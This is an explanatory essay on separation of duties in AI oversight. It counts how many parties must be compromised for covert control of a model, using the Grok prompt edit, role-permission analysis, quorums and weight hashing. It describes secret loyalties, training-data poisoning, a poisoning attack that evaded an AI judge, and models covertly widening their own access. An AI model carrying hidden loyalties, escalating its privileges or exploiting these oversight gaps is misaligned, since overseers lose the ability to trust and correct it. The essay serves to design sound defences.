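# Separation of duties in AI oversight: how many parties must be compromised for covert control

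## What separation of duties is, and what it is meant to prevent in AI

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no party can complete it alone. Banks and armies have long used it to guard against fraud, sabotage and honest mistakes. In AI, the sensitive task is deciding how a widely used model behaves, and separation of duties is meant to prevent someone from making the model serve their private ends while everyone else still trusts it. A party can be a person, a team, an organisation or another AI system.

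A small version of this happened in May 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot, Grok, answers users' questions on the social network X. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to users who had asked about baseball, video games or a streaming service's name change. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers, according to an Associated Press story that Arab News ran as *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial...* (2025).

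xAI explained itself late the next day in a post on X, which appears in full in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, the company said, there had been an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's system prompt, the block of plain-language instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation and that users normally never see. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and it admitted that this change had got round it. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, so that the public could review every change, and to add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. It also promised a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that automated systems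 miss.

The statement does not include names, a motive or the number of people involved. The phrase "an employee" comes from the Associated Press, but it is a fair guess because xAI aimed the new checks at its own staff. There was also a precedent in February 2025, when Grok briefly blocked results that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed one employee for pushing an unapproved prompt change, as Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.

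Changing what Grok told the public was supposed to take at least two people, an author and a reviewer, but as far as outsiders can tell, it took only one. The change came to light because it was clumsy. Golbeck guessed that someone had hard-coded the answer and made a mistake that caused it to appear far more often than intended. If she is right, a more careful edit might have lasted much longer than a day.

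The promise to publish has a mixed record. After Grok posted antisemitic replies in July 2025, xAI blamed a set of faulty instructions, but the software developer Simon Willison could not find one of the sentences xAI quoted anywhere in the history of its published prompts. He attributed this to xAI updating the public copy by hand. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still listed xAI and Anthropic as the only two of eight developers that shared system prompts for their leading models. But in April 2026, Willison (2026) wrote that Anthropic was the only major lab doing so for its chat systems. The two sources may disagree only because a public folder can stay online after its owner stops updating it.

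### Where the idea comes from

The most familiar form of separation of duties is the military two-person rule. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires units that handle nuclear weapons to mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Each must know the task's safety requirements and be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". A unit must report a violation if a lone person had the opportunity to tamper, even if they touched nothing. The guard who controls entry to the zone cannot serve as the second person for someone inside it. A colleague who approves a change to an AI system's prompt without reading it would fail this standard, because they could not detect an incorrect act.

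The rule binds the people who handle the weapons but not the President, who remains the sole authority for their use under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 3150.02* (2024). A company can easily end up with the same arrangement if it requires two signatures for an engineer's actions but none for the chief executive's.

Computer security adopted the idea in 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder listed "separation of privilege" among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They credited Roger Needham with the observation, made two years earlier, that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one. The owner can keep the keys apart and put a different person, organisation or program in charge of each, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" can open the lock. A second keyholder therefore protects against a loyal colleague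 who has been fooled, as well as a disloyal one.

Saltzer and Schroeder make another point that matters at least as much for AI. To find out whether a user can access a file, you have to check whether he has permission, whether he can change the list of people with permission, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on. An engineer who has no right to edit a system prompt, but who administers the software that enforces the review, effectively has that right.

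David Clark and David Wilson gave the principle its standard business example in 1987. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, retell it in four steps: ordering goods and recording the order; recording the invoice and checking it against the order; confirming that the goods arrived and match the invoice; and authorising payment. If different people do the ordering, the receiving and the paying, no one of them can make the firm pay for goods that nobody ordered or that never came. Li and colleagues suggest that three people could be enough for the four steps, provided that whoever places the order never authorises the payment. They also warn that if Bob places an order, then loses his ordering permission and moves to payments, he can approve his own order without holding both permissions at once. The AI equivalent would be a researcher who helps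 train a model and then joins the team that audits it.

Clark and Wilson wanted different people to handle different parts of a transaction because a computer can check that its records agree with each other, but not that they match what is in the warehouse. Only people who each saw a different part of the transaction can give some assurance of that. Similarly, if a log records that a model learned only from approved data, someone other than the person who wrote the log has to check that this is true.

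A party is compromised if it helps a hidden scheme or keeps silent about it, whether out of loyalty or because someone has bribed, threatened, deceived or hacked it. A scheme's collusion threshold is the smallest number of parties that must be compromised for it to succeed. Separation of duties is meant to raise that number above one.

### The life of a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Deciding how it behaves takes more steps than paying an invoice, and the steps can be months apart. Companies publish little about their internal permissions, and practice varies, so the last column of the table below gives only the usual pattern. The order of the steps is also approximate, because staff normally write the behaviour rules before the later rounds of training.

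| Stage | What happens | Who usually decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Staff gather and filter an enormous body of text, code and images; contractors write and grade sample answers | Data teams inside the company |
| Training run | Computers adjust the model until it predicts this material well, then adjust it further towards the answers its makers prefer | Research leads, with executives approving the computing budget |
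| Finished weights | The run produces a file of billions of numbers, the weights, which determine how the model responds | A small group of engineers with access to the file |
| Written behaviour rules | A document describes how the model should act and whose instructions come first | A small policy or alignment team, with sign-off from senior leaders |
| System prompt | Staff write the standing instructions for a particular product | Product engineers, normally after a colleague's review |
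| Release | The company chooses who may use the model and under what safeguards | Senior executives, on advice from safety staff |
| Monitoring | People and software look through live use for misuse and odd behaviour | Internal safety and security teams |
| Audit | Evaluators test the model and sometimes inspect records | Internal teams, and outsiders on terms the company agrees to |

The same company holds nearly all the authority over these eight stages, and the same few executives can often overrule decisions at several stages at once, so the stages do not amount to eight independent parties.

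The stages also differ in how much a reviewer can see. A system prompt is ordinary prose, so a colleague can read a proposed change in minutes, but nobody can read a file of weights that way. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) contrasts a tampered line of code, which security tools can flag, with tampered training data, whose effects disappear into the model's learned behaviour. The second person to sign off on a new set of weights may therefore have looked only at the test results.

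People without formal authority can also influence a model, because much of its training data comes from the public internet. Any division of authority therefore has to start before the training run. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone and outside the company, got the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to drop its safety guardrails by planting text in public code repositories that ended up in its training data. They also cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the weights).

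The written rules give a checker something to compare the model with. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's AI Code of Practice commit to reporting the principles a model should follow, how it should rank competing instructions, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt. Banerjee and Aarne group defences roughly by stage: securing the infrastructure, auditing the data, auditing the finished model, and finally AI control, which means trying to detect and block harmful actions while the model is in use, on the assumption that it may be compromised anyway. They judge all four to be badly underdeveloped.

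### Covert control and secret loyalty

Covert control is control over what an AI system does that its holder hides from the people entitled to know about it. Because the definition depends on who is entitled to know, keeping system prompts private, as six of the eight developers in the Future of Life Institute's survey did, is not enough on its own to make a developer a covert controller. The Grok edit does qualify, because whoever made it kept it from the company's own reviewers as well as from the public.

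A secret loyalty is narrower. It is the model's own concealed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls that person or group the principal, and its examples include a hostile state and an executive at an AI company. The summary in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that someone must have caused the loyalty on purpose. The loyalty may stay dormant until a narrow trigger appears, or it may operate all the time as the model judges its situation. The model may carry out one fixed action or choose for itself what would help the principal. Researchers have already trained proof-of-concept versions into openly available models, and black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only the model's answers, failed to detect the loyalties.

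Deciding whether a real case fits can be hard. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Testing the model alone cannot show whether anyone intended that. The intent behind the Grok edit is also uncertain, because xAI never said whose interests it was meant to serve.

If a company controls a model openly, for example by publishing a rule that the model should favour the company's products, users can complain or leave and regulators can step in. Kwon and colleagues think these pressures may be able to deal with declared loyalties, but that hidden loyalties need technical defences because their makers design them to escape this scrutiny.

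Accidental misalignment, where a model acts on aims that nobody meant it to have, involves no principal. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that government agencies and other high-stakes users should treat the model itself as a possible insider threat. A second reviewer can still help with accidents. xAI attributed Grok's antisemitic replies of July 2025 to a code update with unintended effects, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update stayed live for 16 hours, KEYT reported, and a second reviewer might have caught it. But an accident requires no accomplices, so the collusion threshold does not apply.

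Company security teams have thought most about theft of model weights. Security specialists class this as a breach of confidentiality, since the thief copies the file and can leave the original model working as before. Altering the file is a breach of integrity, and barriers against copying do little to prevent it when an engineer's job includes changing the model.

All this matters more for a widely used model than for a single employee. A corrupt employee does one job in one place, among colleagues who may notice, whereas the model does millions of jobs at once, and every copy has the same hidden disposition, including the copies that check other copies' work. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical 2028 in which a few coding agents write nearly all new American software and a foreign intelligence service has subverted one of them. The company behind it finds out nine months later, when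 nobody can tell safe code from tainted code. Dependence on AI is already well under way, and they cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. Kwon and colleagues, in a post also titled *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, add that models increasingly automate the development of their own successors.

### Five views of what makes a division work

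People who agree that nobody should be able to gain covert control of an AI system alone disagree about how to prevent it. Engineers in the tradition of Saltzer and Schroeder want the technical systems to block any change that lacks the required approvals. Others, including Forethought in its report on AI-enabled coups, hold that parties outside the company must have part of the authority. Some argue from political economy that dividing power works only between parties with conflicting interests. Advocates of openness would rather make every important change visible to many people, any one of whom could raise the alarm. Some who study accidents and organisations warn that adding checks can weaken oversight, because each checker starts to rely on the others.

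## How to count the parties that must be compromised

People who hold any of these five views can use the same counting method, even if they disagree about how much the count matters. Computer scientists developed the method for ordinary business software, and it applies to AI companies with a few additions.

### The basic count

The count starts with a list of who holds each permission that a task needs. According to Li and colleagues, an organisation meets a separation-of-duty policy when no k−1 users together hold all n of those permissions. Here k is the number of people the organisation wants to make necessary, from two up to n. If k is 3, for example, no two people may hold all the permissions between them. The largest k that passes this test is the collusion threshold, at least as far as permissions go. If k = 2 fails, one person holds every permission and the threshold is one.

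At a hypothetical small AI company, getting a new model to the public takes four permissions: changing the training data (1), approving a training run (2), signing the finished weights (3) and releasing the model (4). Signing attaches a cryptographic mark that lets anyone who receives the file confirm that nobody has altered it since. Four people hold these permissions.

| Person | 1: change data | 2: approve training | 3: sign weights | 4: release |
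| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | yes | yes | | |
| B | | yes | yes | |
| C | | | yes | yes |
| D | | | | yes |

Nobody holds all four, so the company meets a policy with k = 2. But A and C hold all four between them, so it fails a policy with k = 3. The count is therefore two, although someone looking at the organisation chart might assume that a scheme would need all four people.

Hiring a fifth person and giving them any of the existing permissions wouldn't raise the count, because A and C could still do everything they can do now. It might lower the count. Taking a permission away can raise it. If C loses the right to sign weights, only B can sign them, and the smallest group that can do everything becomes A, B and either C or D.

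The company could also leave the permissions unchanged and record who performs each step. Li and colleagues call this dynamic separation of duty. A person may hold several permissions, but once they have performed one step on a particular model, the software bars them from the other steps on that model. Only A can change the data, so B has to approve the training, C has to sign and D has to release. This raises the count from two to four, but the process now stops when any of the four is away.

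Some systems use a similar but much weaker rule, which stops a user from acting in two conflicting roles during the same session. Li and colleagues point out that the user can finish the first step, end the session, then start another in the second role and complete the task alone.

Adding E, an administrator who holds none of the four permissions but can grant any of them to anyone, including herself, lowers the count to one. Applying the definition mechanically would miss her, because Li and colleagues assume, to keep the mathematics simple, that having one permission never implies having another. The correct count treats E as holding every permission she could give herself. If a second administrator must approve each grant, the count returns to two.

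### Checking the count in a large company

You can check four people by hand. Large organisations usually attach permissions to roles, such as "data engineer", and assign people to those roles. One person may have several roles, and a senior role may inherit all of a junior role's permissions. Li and colleagues cite a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. To make sure no single user there can complete a task, software has to check 40,000 sets of permissions. Those users form about 800 million pairs and nearly 11 trillion groups of three.

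You can easily prove that an organisation fails its policy by naming k−1 people whose combined permissions are enough to complete the task. Proving that it passes means ruling out every group of that size. Li and colleagues showed that checking whether an organisation passes is coNP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems for which a "no" is easy to confirm. Their proof starts from the set covering problem, which asks whether a fixed number of overlapping sets can include every item on a list. If each item is a permission and each set is a person, this is the same as asking whether that many people could complete the task. No known method is fast for every case, and one exists only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

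A company that just wants to rule out lone actors or pairs can still check directly, because the running time of the straightforward method grows exponentially only in k. Having few permissions also makes the check easier. With four permissions, a person can hold only 15 possible combinations (leaving out "none"). Software can treat everyone with the same combination as interchangeable, which reduces the bank's 40,000 users to at most 15 types. The check becomes difficult when a task involves dozens of separate permissions and the company wants a high count. Training a frontier model could well be such a task, given how many data stores, code repositories and computing clusters it can involve.

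I would guess that a common shortcut causes more trouble in practice.

 

Many companies declare certain pairs of roles mutually exclusive instead of checking the count directly. For instance, they may require that nobody be both the author and the reviewer of a change. Software can enforce such a rule quickly, since the check covers only one person at a time. But working out whether a set of exclusions guarantees the intended count is also coNP-complete, even in the simplest case, where each rule covers two roles and the only aim is that no single person can do everything. Li and colleagues called this result surprising, because people had relied on the approach for years without questioning it. Exclusions also can't help if one role already carries all the permissions.

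The most promising solution is probably to start from the desired count and have software generate the exclusions from it. A company can also translate the question into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that has good solvers. Either way, it has to repeat the work whenever someone attaches one of the relevant permissions to a new role. An AI company that reorganises its teams every few months could easily be relying on an outdated count.

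### Adding secrecy

So far the count covers only what a group is able to do. Covert control must also stay hidden, so the count has to include watchers as well as approvers. An approver must consent before an action can happen. A watcher can't block the action but can see and report it. A covert scheme needs enough approvers to act and the silence of every watcher who would notice.

Suppose the company adds F, who reads the training logs, and G, who monitors the model after release. Neither can stop anything, but both would notice if A and C tampered with a model, so the scheme now needs four compromised parties instead of two. In general, for each group S that could complete the task, you count everyone who is in S or in W(S), the set of watchers who would notice that group's actions. The collusion threshold is the smallest total.

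The same person can be both an approver and a watcher. B plays no part in the scheme by A and C. But if B's job includes seeing every training run, B might notice the scheme, and the count would then be five.

This makes adding watchers an easier way to raise the count. Each new watcher raises it by one if they are independent and would notice every version of the scheme, while giving an existing permission to another party never raises it. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for websites' security certificates, takes this approach to its limit by letting anyone watch.

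A watcher such as F counts only if she can see the change, recognise that something is wrong and report it to someone outside the scheme. If her reports go only to C, then C can suppress them, and F adds nothing to the count. If C also does G's job, there is one fewer person to silence. If E, the administrator, acts alone and can't touch the logs, she still needs F and G to keep quiet, so the count is three. If she can delete the records that both of them rely on, the count is back to one.

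Watchers also act later than approvers. F may report a tampered model only after the public has been using it for weeks, while an approver who refuses to sign prevents the release. After the Grok edit, xAI promised both approvers and watchers.

AI systems belong in the count too. Pistillo and colleagues list covert privilege escalation, in which a model secretly widens its own access, among the behaviours researchers have observed in tests. The company may therefore need to treat a model with narrow official permissions the same way as E, counting the access the model could obtain as well as the access it has.

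### Who has to agree

The effect of adding approvers depends on the rule that combines their decisions. The table below compares three rules for a company with three approvers. It assumes that each approver has a 5% chance of being compromised and is away one day in ten, and that all these events are independent.

| Rule | Compromised approvers needed | Chance that enough are compromised | Chance that enough are at work |
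| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three must agree | 3 | 0.0125% | 72.9% |
| Any two must agree | 2 | 0.725% | 97.2% |
| Any one may act alone | 1 | 14.3% | 99.9% |

If everyone must agree, each new approver makes it harder to get a bad change approved, but one absent or stubborn person can hold up a good one. Requiring only k of n approvers gives up some protection so that work can continue when someone is away.

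If any one of several people may act alone, adding people makes the system weaker. With ten such people, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 40%. Companies are unlikely to call this an approval rule, but they create such a rule whenever they let several on-call engineers skip review in an emergency. The example company also has this rule, because either C or D can release a model without the other.

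"A manager and a clerk must approve" might require two people, or it might allow one person who has both jobs. Li and Wang's *Beyond Separation of Duty* introduces a notation that makes the policy's author specify which is meant. The symbol ⊗ means that different people must meet the two requirements, and ⊙ means that one person may meet both. "Any two of Alice, Bob and Carl" is written {Alice, Bob, Carl} ⊗ {Alice, Bob, Carl}. Li and Wang also argue that specifying the number of people is often not enough, since a policy may need to require that they be accountants or physicians. Similarly, three signatures on a set of model weights provide little assurance if none of the signatories knows how to test a model.

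An earlier version of the paper, by Li, Wang and Tripunitara (2005), shows that changing one symbol in a rule can halve the number of people needed to satisfy it. In its example, a firm can issue a cheque only if two different clerks take part and the approvals total at least three points, with a manager's approval worth two and a supervisor's worth one. If the clerks and approvers must all be different people, at least four are needed. If an approver may also act as a clerk, two people are enough, provided each is both a manager and a clerk. The paper gives a quick procedure for finding this minimum from the written rule alone, assuming the least favourable overlap between jobs. An AI company could run the same check on a rule such as "a research lead and a safety lead must approve each release". One person might be able to satisfy that rule alone while filling both posts during a vacancy.

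### When checks fail together

Suppose three checks must all be compromised before a tampered model can get through, and each has a 0.05 chance of being compromised. If the checks are independent, the chance that all three are compromised is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one in 8,000.

If there is also a 0.01 chance of an event that compromises all three at once, such as an intruder taking over the software that every checker uses, the chance of total failure rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125, or about 0.0101, some 80 times higher. With this shared cause, the chance is about 0.06 with one check, 0.0125 with two, 0.0101 with three and 0.0100 with ten, so adding checks beyond the third barely helps. Halving the chance of the shared event would reduce the risk more than adding any number of checks to the first three.

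Nuclear engineers call this problem common-cause failure and have dealt with it for decades. The simplest method in *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is the beta-factor model. It splits each component's total failure probability, Q, into an independent part, (1 − β)Q, and a shared part, βQ, and assumes that a shared failure disables every component at once. In a system of three components, if Q is 0.05 and β is one fifth, the shared part is 0.01 and the chance that all three fail is about 0.0101.

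That model leaves out causes that affect two components and spare the third. The NRC's own reactor models use a more detailed version, in which α₁, α₂ and α₃ are the shares of failure events that hit exactly one, two or three components. For a system that works as long as one of its three components does, the chance of failure is approximately

(α₁Q)³ + (3/2)(α₁Q)(α₂Q) + α₃Q.

The first term covers three separate failures, the second covers a shared failure of two components plus a separate failure of the third, and the last covers all three failing together. Suppose Q is 0.05 again, and 95% of failure events hit one component, 3% hit two and only 2% hit all three. The probability that all three fail is then about 0.0012, nearly ten times the figure for independent components.

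The NRC can estimate these shares from years of equipment failure records. AI oversight has no comparable public record, so any value of β for a company's safety reviews is a guess. Engineers can also treat the wear on a pump as random, whereas someone who wants to corrupt a model has a reason to look for whatever the checks have in common.

The handbook suggests looking for shared causes in operating conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. For AI oversight, the equivalents might be a common boss, a common set of logs or a common underlying model. Components that look different can still fail for the same reason. In 1998, at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee, pumps driven by electric motors and pumps driven by turbines both failed because of problems with their packing, the material that seals a pump. The handbook also warns that a different manufacturer does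 not necessarily mean a different design. The same caution applies to AI checkers from different developers, whose errors can be correlated.

### How long a secret lasts

Adding participants also makes a leak more likely. If each of N participants independently has a chance p of leaking the secret in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. When p is 0.1, the chance is 19% for two people, 34% for four and 65% for ten.

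Keeping a secret for longer raises the chance of exposure, just as adding people does. If the yearly chances are independent too, two people who must keep a secret for five years have the same 65% chance of exposure as ten people who must keep it for one. This matters for a secret loyalty meant to lie dormant in a model for years, provided the people who put it there still have something to reveal.

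The expression comes from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), written to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the Moon landings. Grimes then treats the result as an average number of leaks per year and puts it into a second formula, 1 − e^(−t × rate), where rate is that average and t is the time in years. That lowers the first-year figures to 17% for two people and 48% for ten.

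Because of the extra step, the rate can never exceed one leak per unit of time. If the unit is a year, the chance of exposure in the first year can't exceed 63%, even with a million conspirators. The result also depends on the unit chosen. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, works in weeks and finds that a conspiracy of about three million people would have at least even odds of exposure within four weeks. If the calculation used years and the same leak rate per person, reaching even odds would take about 36 weeks. The problem nearly disappears when the group is small and leaks are rare, but the simpler expression avoids it entirely.

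The value of p is a bigger uncertainty. Grimes's estimates from three exposed scandals range from about 4 in a million to 2.5 in 10,000 per person per year. He deliberately kept them low by counting far more people as being in on each secret than probably were. Even at the top of his range, a group of ten would have only about a 0.25% chance of exposure in a year, compared with 65% when p is 0.1. A company therefore can't use the formula to determine whether needing ten accomplices is a strong protection or almost none.

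The value of p also depends on people's circumstances. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility": a conspiracy is defectible if its members would lose little and gain a lot by leaving. An employee who can report wrongdoing safely is more likely to do so than one who expects to lose a career over it. The formula also assumes that one leak ends the scheme, but it may not if the person who receives the report ignores it.

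### What the number leaves out

The count treats all parties as equally hard to compromise. A design that needs two people from rival organisations could be safer than one that needs three people who share a manager. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes judging both human insiders and AI models by their means, motive and opportunity, which would give a company some basis for comparing them. The paper predicts that arguments that AI models lack the means will weaken as the models become more capable. It rates access controls as more reliable, as long as the company regularly has people try to get round them, but predicts that the motives of AI models will probably matter most in the long run.

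Rank also matters. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders can present unusual access as a business need and may be able to influence internal reviews. If A and C work for the same executive, the count is still two, but that executive may be able to pressure both. Junior researchers pose a different problem because they handle the training data and the weights directly, and their actions attract less attention than an executive's.

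Deception complicates the count further, because an approver who signs off on a tampered model in good faith counts as compromised but has no secret to leak. If a scheme needs four parties and two of them have been fooled, only two know about it. With p at 0.1, the chance of a leak in the first year is then 19%, rather than the 34% it would be if all four knew. The number of insiders who know can even be zero, as with the text planted in DeepSeek R1's training data. Inspecting the data more closely may not solve this. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the tainted examples even with exact information about how the tampering worked. A signature on the weights would not help either, because it shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone signed it.

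Finally, a count holds only while the rules it assumes are in force. E could defeat the example company's division of authority by granting herself permissions. An executive who isn't in the table but can suspend the release procedure could also defeat it. To account for such people, the company has to count the parties needed to complete the task by changing the rules, and use that number if it is smaller. If a release needs four signatures but one executive can waive the requirement unnoticed, the collusion threshold is one.

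## The view that the division should be built into the technical systems

Security engineers point out that people can waive a written rule, often with a good excuse. If a machine needs two keys to act, someone with only one must find the second or break the machine. If xAI's servers had rejected every prompt that lacked two valid approvals, whoever made the Grok edit of May 2025 would have needed a colleague's help or a way into the server software. Either would have taken time and left evidence, and the check would have applied to every attempt, even when no one else was awake.

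The engineers say that a collusion threshold of two means little when only a policy document supports it, and that software, cryptography and locked hardware can enforce it. They don't claim that this makes covert control impossible. Whether they are right depends on what each mechanism forces people to do and on who maintains it.

### Two approvals before anything happens

The simplest mechanism is dual authorisation, where software carries out a sensitive action only after two authorised parties approve it. In a May 2025 report on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are stricter safeguards for more capable models, Anthropic describes a working version called two-party control. An employee who needs access to model weights has to authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request, and the permission expires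 automatically. Anthropic had recommended this approach two years earlier in *Frontier Model Security*, which said that nobody should have standing access to critical systems and that even young labs could manage this.

Under this system, an intruder who takes over one employee's account still has to fool a second person. Security staff also have a short list of requests to watch instead of a large group of permanently trusted people.

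However, the second person approves only the access, not the changes the first person makes. A researcher with permission to modify the weights can make harmful changes until that permission expires. To prevent covert control, a company also needs a second approval of the altered file before anyone uses it.

Requiring dual authorization can be a problem in emergencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a warning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that organisations should consider the risks of dual authorization when public safety requires an immediate response. NIST also suggests rotating authorization duties to make collusion harder, so that the same two people don't approve each other's requests for years.

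Much of the emergency problem goes away if one person can take a model offline or return to the last approved version, while anything new needs two approvals. One person can safely have this power because two people have already approved the version being restored. When a faulty update made Grok post antisemitic replies in July 2025, such a rule would have let any engineer on duty remove the update.

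Some emergencies require a new change from whoever is available. For these, companies often provide "break-glass" access, which lets one person act without approval and alerts others. Google Cloud offers customers a check on new software that includes this option and records each use. With break-glass access, the second person monitors changes instead of approving them. This protects against a lone insider only if the alert reaches someone who will look at it soon and who can't be the person who used the access.

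### Splitting a key between several people

Approval software has an administrator. Cryptographers can reduce the need to trust that person by splitting the key among several holders, so that no single share is useful on its own. The standard method is secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979.

The scheme relies on the fact that two points determine a line, while infinitely many lines pass through one point. Suppose a company wants any two of three people to be able to recover a secret number, 13. It picks a random slope, say 5, and calculates 13 + 5x using a different value of x for each person. It then divides each result by 17 and keeps only the remainder as that person's share, so that the size of the share doesn't reveal anything about the secret.

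| Holder | x | 13 + 5x | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 23 | 6 |
| Chloe | 3 | 28 | 11 |

If Ana and Chloe meet, they can see that the share rises from 1 to 11 over two steps, or 5 per step. Going back one step from Ana's share gives 1 − 5 = −4, which is 13 on the 17-hour clock. Ben and Chloe, or Ana and Ben, would get the same answer.

Ana learns nothing about the secret from her share alone. Her share of 1 fits a secret of 0 with a slope of 1, a secret of 1 with a slope of 0, a secret of 2 with a slope of 16, and so on through all 17 possibilities. A faster computer wouldn't help her, because her share doesn't contain enough information to rule out any of them. Real systems use the same method with very large numbers. To require three people, they use a curve that takes three points to determine. In general, a polynomial of degree k − 1 makes k shares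 both necessary and sufficient to recover the secret, regardless of how the organisation is structured.

Whoever controls the machine that creates the shares, or the machine that puts them back together, can copy the whole key. One solution is a threshold signature, where each holder's device computes part of a signature and nobody ever assembles the key. Another is to lock the key inside tamper-resistant hardware and split only the means of switching the hardware on.

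The internet's naming system has used the second solution since 2010. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, looks after a root key, which computers use as the starting point for checking that the answers they get about internet addresses are genuine. Devices at two sites, in California and Virginia, hold the key. Each site has seven crypto officers, volunteers from the internet community who are not ICANN employees, and at least three of them must take part before the device will sign anything. Another seven people hold shares of the key that protects the backup, and five of them would be needed to restore the root key if the devices failed.

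ICANN therefore requires a larger quorum for the rarer and more dangerous task than for routine work. The table below shows the effect, using the same made-up odds as earlier (5% compromised, 10% away).

| Task | Quorum | Chance that enough are compromised | Chance that enough are available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine signing | 3 of 7 | 0.38% | 99.98% |
| Restoring the backup | 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 97.4% |

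Routine signing is better protected than the first row suggests. The officers' smartcards stay in safe deposit boxes on site, and ICANN's staff control the room and the safes, so three corrupt officers would also need help from staff. The ceremonies normally take place four times a year and follow a published script, and anybody can watch the video.

ICANN has also dealt with emergencies. In February 2020, a safe that wouldn't open delayed the ceremony by several days. Two months later, the pandemic prevented the officers from travelling. Some of them sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN's staff and watched remotely while the staff did the work. ICANN produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, so that the next ceremony could wait. For that day, the officers were closer to watchers than approvers. It's hard to see what else ICANN could have done, but the episode shows that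 even a careful k-of-n design can depend on the honesty of the people in the building.

An AI company could hold a ceremony like this for a major release, but not each time a training run updates the weights.

### Tying the running model to the approved one

Once people have approved a model, the company has to make sure that this is the model it runs. The usual tool is a hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Changing a single number among the billions in a set of weights gives a different hash. The approvers sign the hash of a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights. Each server recalculates the hash and loads the file only if the result matches the signed hash.

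Banerjee and Aarne want companies to repeat this check periodically while the model is in use, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel, so that a compromised server can't just report the expected answer. They also want several people to authorise each deployment, and an independent check that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint. A log should record who approved the deployment, what testing they relied on and how the model is supposed to behave.

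The system prompt needs the same protection. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an attacker could replace the prompt without changing the weights. A hash check on Grok's weights, for example, would not have caught the May 2025 edit to its system prompt.

Checking weights during training is much harder because they change with every update, so there is no approved file to compare them with. An auditor can only find out what the weights should be by repeating the update from the same starting point, with the same data and the same random choices. Even then the result may differ slightly, because thousands of chips don't always add numbers in the same order, and the rounding errors grow. A mismatch could therefore come from tampering or from rounding. Banerjee and Aarne think that training runs an auditor can reproduce exactly are a promising direction, but say that they need more research.

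A full record of training would be enormous. Banerjee and Aarne list what it might contain for each update: the weights before and after, the gradients (the calculated adjustments), the optimizer's internal state, the settings, the random seeds and the batch of data. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so saving only the weights after each of 100,000 updates would take 200,000 terabytes.

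A less demanding option is to save occasional snapshots of the model during training and have an auditor rerun a few randomly chosen stretches. If the auditor reruns a tenth of the stretches, someone who tampers with one has a 10% chance of being caught, and someone who tampers with ten has a 65% chance. But this only shows that the computers ran the training as recorded. If someone poisoned the training data, the auditor will use the same data and get the same poisoned model.

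Hashes and signatures also don't prevent two signers from approving something neither of them understands. ICANN's ceremony largely avoids this problem because its participants have a fairly simple check to make. They follow a script and compare the hash of the request in front of them with the hash of the request the sender says it submitted. Two people signing a set of weights can make the same comparison, but they learn only that they have the file the testers tested.

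Having people sign for things they can check would probably help. One person could sign that the training data matches the approved list, another that they ran a named set of tests on the model file with a specific hash, and a third that the servers are running that file. The release software would require all three signatures. Nobody would be signing that the model is safe, and any false statement would have a particular person's name on it. Problems the tests missed could still go undetected.

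### Data, logs and separate teams

Since a hash can't reveal poisoned data, Banerjee and Aarne propose dividing control over the data too, so that changing a dataset requires several people's authorisation. They also propose write-once storage, in which the hardware or software lets people add records but not alter or delete them. The company should keep copies in different places, rehash them periodically, and record every filter and transformation it applies. For material from the web, it should also record the address and date.

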